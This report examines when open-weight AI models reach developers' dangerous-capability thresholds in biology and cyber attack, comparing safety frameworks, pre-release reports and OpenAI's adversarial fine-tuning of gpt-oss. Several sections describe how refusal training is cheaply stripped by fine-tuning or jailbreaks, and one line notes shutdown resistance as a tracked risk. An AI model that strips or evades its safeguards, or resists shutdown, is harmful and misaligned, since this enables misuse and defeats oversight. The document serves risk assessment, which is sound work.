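# When open-weight AI models approach dangerous capability thresholds: the evidence

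## Open weights, capability thresholds and the diffusion lag

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. A closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers under its developer's control, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API).

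Many leading developers have published safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous ability, usually called capability thresholds, in areas such as biology, cyber attack and automated AI research. The developers commit to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. Most of these safeguards control who uses the model and how, which a developer can no longer do after publishing the weights. Researchers therefore want to know when open-weight models reach the abilities that led closed-weight developers to add protection, and how long they take to get there.

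### What publishing the weights permits

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that a fairly short program combines with a user's text to produce an answer. Most of the money goes into training, which sets these numbers, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

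Anyone who holds the file can run the model on their own or rented hardware, and the developer sees none of it. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their choosing so that its behaviour or knowledge changes. They can also compress it, merge it with another model, edit individual weights or train a smaller model on its answers, and then post the result for others. Researchers use these freedoms to study how models work, to adapt them to languages that large companies neglect and to keep medical data off other people's servers. The same tools will remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon. (Publishing weights falls short of open source in the usual sense, since most developers keep back their training data and code.)

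Once a model's weights are released, nobody can take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody else stored or reposted. Flaws are also harder to fix. A company can correct a model that runs on its own servers for every user at once, while the publisher of open weights can only offer a new version and hope that people switch.

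In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, the company behind the open-weight GLM models, describe releasing a model's weights as irreversible, so a developer that waits can still choose to release them later. They say the release of GLM-5.3 followed this logic. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations.

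Even after publication, the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the direct risk at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They also point out that this barrier offers limited protection, because one such group can strip the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else.

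### Which safeguards survive

Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. System-level safeguards are the controls around a hosted model: classifiers that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, monitoring of accounts over time, identity checks and bans.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three arguments a developer might make for why malicious users could not do severe harm with a capable model: the model robustly refuses to help them, monitors catch them before they have done unacceptable damage, or only trustworthy people have access. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer monitor use or restrict access, so it can rely only on the argument from refusal.

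Refusal training can be removed with little money or data. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples for a similar result. Newer training methods are meant to make safeguards resist tampering, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that reversed these safeguards too, with fewer than 100 examples. Zhan and colleagues also removed protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can shut the service down.

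One model-level measure, filtering hazardous material out of the training data, holds up better. The model never learns the material, so an attacker has to teach it the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda by AI scientists from several countries, cites a study in which filtering biohazard text made a model over ten times as resistant to relearning as methods applied after training did. Tse and colleagues note that a user can get around this defence by giving the model the missing documents along with the question.

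Some developers publish a separate filter model alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as an example. These filters help businesses that want a safe product, but a malicious user can run the model without them.

So the same ability probably carries more risk in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this into a simple model. For each route of attack they write expected yearly harm as

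E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the routes, and multiply the total by an exposure factor s that depends on how the developer releases the model. A public API has s = 1, vetted access has less, and open weights can have more. If s were 2 for open weights, a developer with a fixed limit on harm could tolerate only half as much AI-enabled harm, as measured behind an API, before the limit was reached. Nobody has measured s, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as uncited assumptions. The direction is much easier to defend than any number.

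Tse and colleagues reach a similar view without using algebra. They think thresholds for open-weight models may need to be lower, and that testers should assess what a well-resourced attacker could do with a model after fine-tuning it. They also acknowledge that defenders could use the weights to make society more resilient, which would weigh against lowering the thresholds.

### How the developers define their thresholds

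OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. High covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical covers those that could create "a qualitatively new threat vector". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

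Anthropic ties its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASL). In 2025, a model that reached CBRN-3, its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, needed ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant for substantially increased risk of catastrophic misuse. The 2026 versions of its policy instead use CB-1 for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them as an early warning. Meta labels its catastrophic outcomes in chemistry and biology CB1 and CB2, which are unrelated to Anthropic's similar labels. Meta's framework is especially relevant here because the company has published weights for years. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model at its "high" risk level.

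The table compares the biological definitions. The wording comes from OpenAI's framework, Anterola and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which collects the definitions of that industry body's members as of May 2025.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
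| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody (the model works alone) | "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat | None |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | People "with basic technical backgrounds" | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None |
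| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | For example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Cause damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | None |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| Meta, CB1 and CB2 | "Small cells" of people with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex workflows; "consistently execute" complex wet-lab protocols | Public tools at the time |

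The companies largely agree on the lower level, where each is concerned with uplift to people without specialist training. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using the internet alone, and 25 of 100 complete it using the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The companies agree less on the upper level. Anterola and colleagues found no published Google DeepMind equivalent to CB-2 or Critical.

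The cyber definitions have less in common. OpenAI's High level applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Its Critical level applies to a model that can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity across many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind's threshold applies to a model that gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the version Anterola and colleagues examined, had no formal cyber threshold.

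A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against a 2024 baseline. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI tracks a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown only as a research category, with no High or Critical threshold.

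### Where the wording leaves room for judgement

These definitions depend largely on the words "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which have no agreed meaning, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Two companies could disagree in good faith about whether the 15 points of uplift in the example above put a model over the threshold.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for open-weight models. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses against a fixed standard, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose a new open-weight model can coach a novice through a dangerous protocol, and three other downloadable models already can. Its marginal risk is small, though the risk added by a series of such releases can add up to a lot. Its absolute risk, measured by comparing that novice with one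 who has only the tools of 2021, is as great as if it had been the first model of its kind. OpenAI's frozen baseline therefore favours an absolute reading of risk, while Meta's moving baseline favours a marginal one.

OpenAI nonetheless keeps a marginal-risk clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the other developer. An open-weight release could trigger this clause.

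Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. For example, a model that fails a hacking exercise may succeed when given a computer to run code on and allowed to retry after errors. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and its framework calls for fine-tuning during tests if the company plans to publish the weights. Even with good tests, the conclusion depends on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

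Anthropic has been unusually frank about the difficulty. Anterola and colleagues report that in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the document that accompanies a release), the company conceded that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed CB-1. It also wrote that, on a literal reading of CB-2, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. It rejected that reading as remote from the risk it cares about and said it would probably revise the text. That decision may well be sensible, but an outsider with the published definition and a full set of test scores could not have predicted it.

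The problem goes beyond one company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Totals ranged from 8% to 34%, and no company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's behavior could be better or worse than its score.

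### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

The frameworks describe what happens when a model reaches a threshold, but developers have usually announced something weaker than a confirmed crossing. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added heightened safeguards because models had triggered early-warning tests, or because the companies could not rule out that further testing would show a crossing. Anthropic provisionally applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it stated that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold.

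A precautionary decision makes sense when tests can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous. To rule that out, a company needs tests that a dangerous model would pass and this one fails. Once a model passes most of the available tests, the company can't do this, but a high score on virology questions still doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through both stages within a month. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it now believed the model met the threshold. Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview*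 (2026). OpenAI was by then rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026), so the 2025 definitions may not last.

The main decisions of this kind on closed-weight models, from May 2025 to September 2026, were these:

| Date | Model | Domain and level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biology: CBRN-3, with ASL-3 safeguards | Precaution |
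| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology: High | Precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Biology: High | Precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | CBRN: alert threshold, below the critical capability level | Early warning, with precautionary safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyber: High | Precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Biology: CB-1 | Continuation of the earlier precaution |
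| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Biology and cyber: High | Continued status in biology; test results in cyber |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber: Critical | Finding that the model meets the threshold |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Biology: CB-1 | CB-1 safeguards in place |

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4.8 safeguards equivalent to ASL-3 in 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how models handle risky biology questions, reports that Anthropic did so because of evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold.

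The controls on Claude Opus 4 in the table were a precaution. Anthropic could not show that the model was safe, but nobody had shown that it was dangerous either. Matching its scores on biology tests is therefore not enough to establish whether an open-weight model is dangerous. Anthropic could respond to this doubt by adding classifiers, monitoring use and loosening the controls later if the worry faded, whereas a developer about to publish weights has to withhold them or accept the risk permanently.

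### The diffusion lag

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed-weight model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. If a closed model first completes a certain simulated cyber attack in April and an open-weight model first does so the following January, the lag for that capability is nine months. Published estimates for general ability range from several months to about a year. During the lag, safeguards on closed models cover every publicly available model with that capability, and vaccine makers, software companies and governments have some time to prepare. After the lag, someone whom Claude refuses can download an open-weight model with the same capability.

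Lags measured from the dates in the table are uncertain, because those dates may not mark when a model gained the dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic was no longer confident that it could rule out the capability, but the capability may have arrived earlier or later, and Claude Opus 4 may still have lacked it.

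## What developers report before releasing weights

The dates when closed-weight models received heightened safeguards come from their developers' announcements. For open-weight models, too, the first evidence about dangerous abilities usually comes from the developer, which tests the model before publishing the weights and decides how much of the results to share. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai have tested and reported on their models in very different ways.

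### Meta's Llama models

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and described two uplift studies in the accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the first, 62 volunteers from inside the company, 25 with experience in offensive security and 37 novices, each attempted two hacking challenges of similar difficulty. They had only the internet for one challenge, then the internet and the model for the other. Neither group completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model.

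Everyone used the model on the second challenge, so any benefit from practice would have looked like uplift. This makes the null result a little more convincing. But if the second challenge was harder than the first, the design could have hidden a real effect.

In the second study, on chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. Control teams used only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success.

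Meta found no significant uplift overall, or in separate analyses of the 405B model, the 70B model, chemical scenarios and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to the threat from chemical and biological weapons. The study tested planning over a single day, so it could not detect uplift from a model that mainly helps troubleshoot weeks of failed laboratory work. It also tested models from 2024, so its results don't apply to the much stronger models of 2026.

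Meta gave less detail for Llama 4 in April 2025. According to the model card, the company ran expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons risks, and used hacking challenges to test the abilities a catastrophic cyber attack would require. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. The card gave no scores for these tests, so readers could not check the conclusion from the card.

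### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. It published its fullest safety account eight months later, in September, with the version of the R1 paper in *Nature*.

DeepSeek mostly reports how often R1 gives harmful answers. It used public and in-house sets of unsafe questions, tested several languages, and tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It rated R1's inherent safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating rose to superior with DeepSeek's "risk control system", a filter around the model that someone who downloads R1 can leave off. The moderate rating therefore applies to the open weights, but only until someone fine-tunes them.

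According to Tse and colleagues, DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model's harmful advice more practical, and that later fine-tuning can further weaken the model's protections.

The larger limitation is that a refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests, while capability thresholds concern how much it could help if it complied. A model that answers every question about pathogens incorrectly would do worse on a test like DeepSeek's than one that can answer correctly but refuses, even though the second would be much more dangerous once its weights were public. DeepSeek's account therefore gives little idea of how close R1 came to a threshold in biology or cyber attack, and outside testers had to measure this.

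### Meta's report on Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is much closer to the assessments that closed-weight developers publish. Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters, built for writing and reasoning about code. Meta first released it in September 2025. The report is dated May 2026 but compares CWM with three open-weight models from 2025: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

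For the hacking tests, Meta gave each model two basic tools (a command line and a Python interpreter) and ten attempts of up to 15 minutes per challenge. A model passed a challenge if any attempt succeeded. The table also includes a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice cyber knowledge (WMDP) | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
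| Cybench, professional-level challenges passed, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box, practice machines taken over, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack The Box, average share of steps completed | 41.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Meta's private exploitation challenges passed, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The Hack The Box result is the most informative. Meta told the four models which kinds of flaw each machine had, and when a model failed a step, Meta gave it the answer and let it continue. Even with this help, none of the models took over a machine. Meta's framework covers much harder attacks, such as an automated one that compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish.

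Meta sorted its biology tests by how closely they relate to weapons. The public tests cover reading the scientific literature, understanding laboratory protocols and answering multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. The private dual-use tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, cover skills used in both ordinary research and weapons work. The high-risk tests, which correspond directly to work on harmful agents or stand-ins for them, are the Human Pathogen Capability Test and two of Meta's own, BioKnowledge Proxy and BioProtocol Proxy.

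CWM consistently scored at or below the level of the other three models on the biology tests. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of CB1 or CB2, the catastrophic chemical and biological outcomes in its framework. It rated CWM's risk "moderate", which permits release.

Meta compared CWM only with other open-weight models, so the scores support a claim about marginal risk. They support a claim about absolute risk only where every model fell far short, as on Hack The Box.

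Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend for published weights, since a non-expert can download a version that an expert has already altered. Leaving out fine-tuning may also have affected the results. Meta noticed that models sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge without attempting it, possibly because of their safety training, and thought this might help explain why gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard Cybench challenges. Fine-tuning could remove that reluctance. Meta acknowledged that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning and said it planned to include it in future.

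The omission probably didn't change the conclusion for CWM, because the model was so far from what the framework describes. The same omission would be much harder to justify for a model near a threshold.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, and that it would at first give access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments.

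Z.ai reports its own test results in the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in software and trigger them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack.

| Z.ai's reported score | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
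| ExploitBench | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved of 869 (six-hour limit) | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The first three models are open-weight and the other two are closed. The top models are effectively tied on CyberGym. Z.ai describes GLM-5.3 as state of the art there, but it leads Fable 5 by only 0.7 points, or about eleven of the 1,507 tasks, and its score comes from a single run, which chance alone would move by about a point. The closed models were still well ahead in exploitation, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 improved greatly on GLM-5.2 in both exploitation tests, and those gains are much harder to attribute to chance.

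Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* card labels the Anthropic model in its comparison "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the same scores to Claude Mythos 5. If "fallback" means that another model took over when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, the scores may understate what Anthropic's strongest model could do without those safeguards.

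Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in simulated environments. According to DeepLearning.AI, the company was surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

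On 19 August Z.ai opened the API for GLM-5.3 and set 28 August as the date for releasing the weights, according to the Taiwanese news report *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代* (聯合新聞網). Z.ai kept to the plan, and *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (ilsoftware.it, 2026) confirms that it published the weights after roughly two weeks. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads in one month and lists 37 compressed versions. The licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, which may restrain cloud businesses but won't stop criminals from using the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

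The delay may have helped defenders. Z.ai says its models found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reports that more than 1,000 of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity, while ilsoftware.it describes 1,097 as medium to high. But two weeks is a short time to fix flaws across hundreds of projects and get users to install the fixes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", although OpenAI competes with Z.ai.

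The delay is hard to assess as a safety test. The model card gives capability scores but no safety evaluation results. Tse and colleagues say Z.ai released the weights only after safety evaluations were complete, but three of the eight authors work at Z.ai, and their only source is the company's post of 14 August, published before the two-week delay began. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it already expected to release the weights. It has not said what finding would have changed that plan.

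### How much a developer's report can prove

A developer's report is most convincing when it shows that the model can do something. If a company publishes its test settings and reports that its model solved 130 exploitation tasks, other people can download the weights and try to reproduce the result. They can't do this with a closed model unless the company gives them access. The developer may still have a motive to exaggerate, since a high cyber score advertises the product, but a false claim about open weights is fairly easy to expose.

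Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. The developer chooses the tests, the tools, the time limit and the kind of attacker to assume, and each choice can lower the score. Meta stopped each attempt at a hacking challenge after 15 minutes, having found that more time rarely helped its four models. A year later, GLM-5.3 solved 130 ExploitGym tasks, up from 105, when Z.ai extended the time limit from two hours to six. Private tests, such as Meta's high-risk biology proxies, keep the answers out of training data but prevent outsiders from checking the results.

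Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they assume before they test, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He finds that developers routinely leave these assumptions unstated. By that standard, Meta deserves some credit for stating its assumption about fine-tuning, because doing so let readers see why it was weak.

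A report also covers only the version the developer tested. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that nobody yet has a practical way to evaluate the thousands of modified models that follow, particularly when the tests involve costly fine-tuning. The paper identifies only one developer, OpenAI with gpt-oss, that had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before a release.

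The most systematic check on developers comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss risks specific to published weights. They proposed four approaches suited to those risks, then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 and found that one family met all four and most met none.

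This finding is about how developers evaluate their models, so it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Many open-weight models are probably too weak to need elaborate tests. But for most of these families, a lack of alarming results from the developer is very weak evidence of safety, because the developer did not use the kinds of evaluation that open-weight models need.

### A lower threshold for published weights

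Tse and colleagues argue for lower open-weight thresholds partly on the basis of what a developer should measure. A company with a closed model can assess it as people will use it, with safeguards in place, but a company about to publish weights should assess the most that a well-resourced user could extract by fine-tuning. The open-weight model therefore crosses a given threshold with less capability at release.

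Suppose a company sets its limit at a score of 60 on a test of exploitation, and a capable team could add 20 points by fine-tuning. A model that scores 45 is under the limit if its weights stay closed, but releasing them would put it over, because someone could then fine-tune it to 65.

Tse and colleagues' second reason for a lower threshold is that published weights reach more people, in settings where nobody is watching. If a developer has fine-tuned its model as an attacker would and measured the result, it has already accounted for the first reason, and lowering the threshold for that reason too would count the same risk twice. Only the wider exposure would still justify a lower threshold.

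The framework distinguishes four kinds of user. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, while professional teams can fully retrain it and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer. Tse and colleagues want the worst case to cover these well-resourced actors. They consider testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release, and want developers to test again after any material change in post-training.

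The final judgement on whether to release a model also depends on how well society can withstand and recover from misuse, so the same model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. If a model crosses one of the framework's red lines, its developer should suspend the release. In the zone below the red lines, the developer can release the model in stages or restrict access.

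The framework, however, bases the intensity of testing on how close a model is to the closed frontier, with only light measures for models well below it. Because the frontier moves, a model could be well behind the best closed systems of late 2026 and still be more capable than Claude Opus 4 was in May 2025, when Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model would provide a dangerous level of help with biology.

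The framework also does not specify how much lower the threshold should be, and GLM-5.3 shows why this is difficult to decide. Z.ai made it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public under a permissive licence. Post-training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score and tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved. Another group with Z.ai's resources might have achieved similar gains with the published weights. To apply the rule to GLM-5.2 before its release, Z.ai would have had to predict a gain that, by its own account, came faster than it expected.

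## Fine-tuning experiments that estimate the worst case

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, though OpenAI had already tried it on gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in hazardous biology and hacking, then tested it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

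The study concerns gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its size as 117 billion parameters. The model fits on a single high-end graphics chip, so a small company or a university laboratory could run it.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. But the attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

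That is a generous budget. OpenAI spent 2.1 million chip-hours training gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The researchers also used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models, and few real attackers could match it.

OpenAI first trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused harmful requests and kept its scores on a general science test. This step takes far less than the full budget, since RAND has found that safeguards are cheap to remove. OpenAI then trained two specialist versions, one for biology and one for cyber attack. It left out AI self-improvement because it thought gpt-oss was far from the High threshold there and that a little more training would not close the gap.

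The comparison models were three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

### The biology results

The biology version practised using a web browser and working through biology problems. OpenAI then gave it four main tests:

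- **Tacit knowledge** is a multiple-choice test of practical know-how that people usually learn by doing the work or by knowing others in the field. OpenAI wrote it with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific and never published it.
- **Long-form questions**, also written with Gryphon Scientific, cover the stages of creating a biological threat. Another AI model grades the answers against an expert rubric.
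- **ProtocolQA** asks what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure, with 108 questions and short written answers.
- **TroubleshootingBench** asks the same sort of question about 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not online, so a model can't have memorised them.

OpenAI published the scores as charts. The model scores below come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an apparently machine-written summary of the paper, so they deserve some caution. They fit Wallace and colleagues' description of the charts, except on tacit knowledge. The expert scores come from OpenAI and the paper.

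| Model (scores in %) | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Full biology tuning, with browser | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
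| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 (consensus); 63 (80th percentile) | About 20 | 54 (80th percentile); 42 (median) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The untuned model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer. Once OpenAI removed the refusals, the same model scored 62.5%, about three times the expert baseline.

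After that, the browser helped most on tacit knowledge, adding about eight points. The specialist biology training added less than one point there and one to five points on the other tests. Wallace and colleagues likewise attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. They also tried taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at the same question, which didn't help.

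The tuned model was much weaker at debugging laboratory work than at answering questions. It scored 28% on ProtocolQA, well below the median expert, even though OpenAI had added training aimed at that skill. A novice in a laboratory would probably need this kind of help often, so the weakness supports OpenAI's conclusion. But all four evaluations are written tests, and nobody in the study did laboratory work with the model's help.

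OpenAI has reported conflicting results on the tacit knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model beat o3 by one point, but in the model card OpenAI names o3 as the best performer. The Papernotes figures also put the tuned model behind, by 1.2 points. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss for the paper and the released version for the card, which may explain the difference. A gap of about a point either way is too small to matter much, so it seems fairest to call the two models level on this test.

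### Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models

The table supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not greatly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Kimi K2 nearly matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, and R1 and Qwen3 Thinking scored slightly higher than it on the long-form questions. The fine-tuned model had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench.

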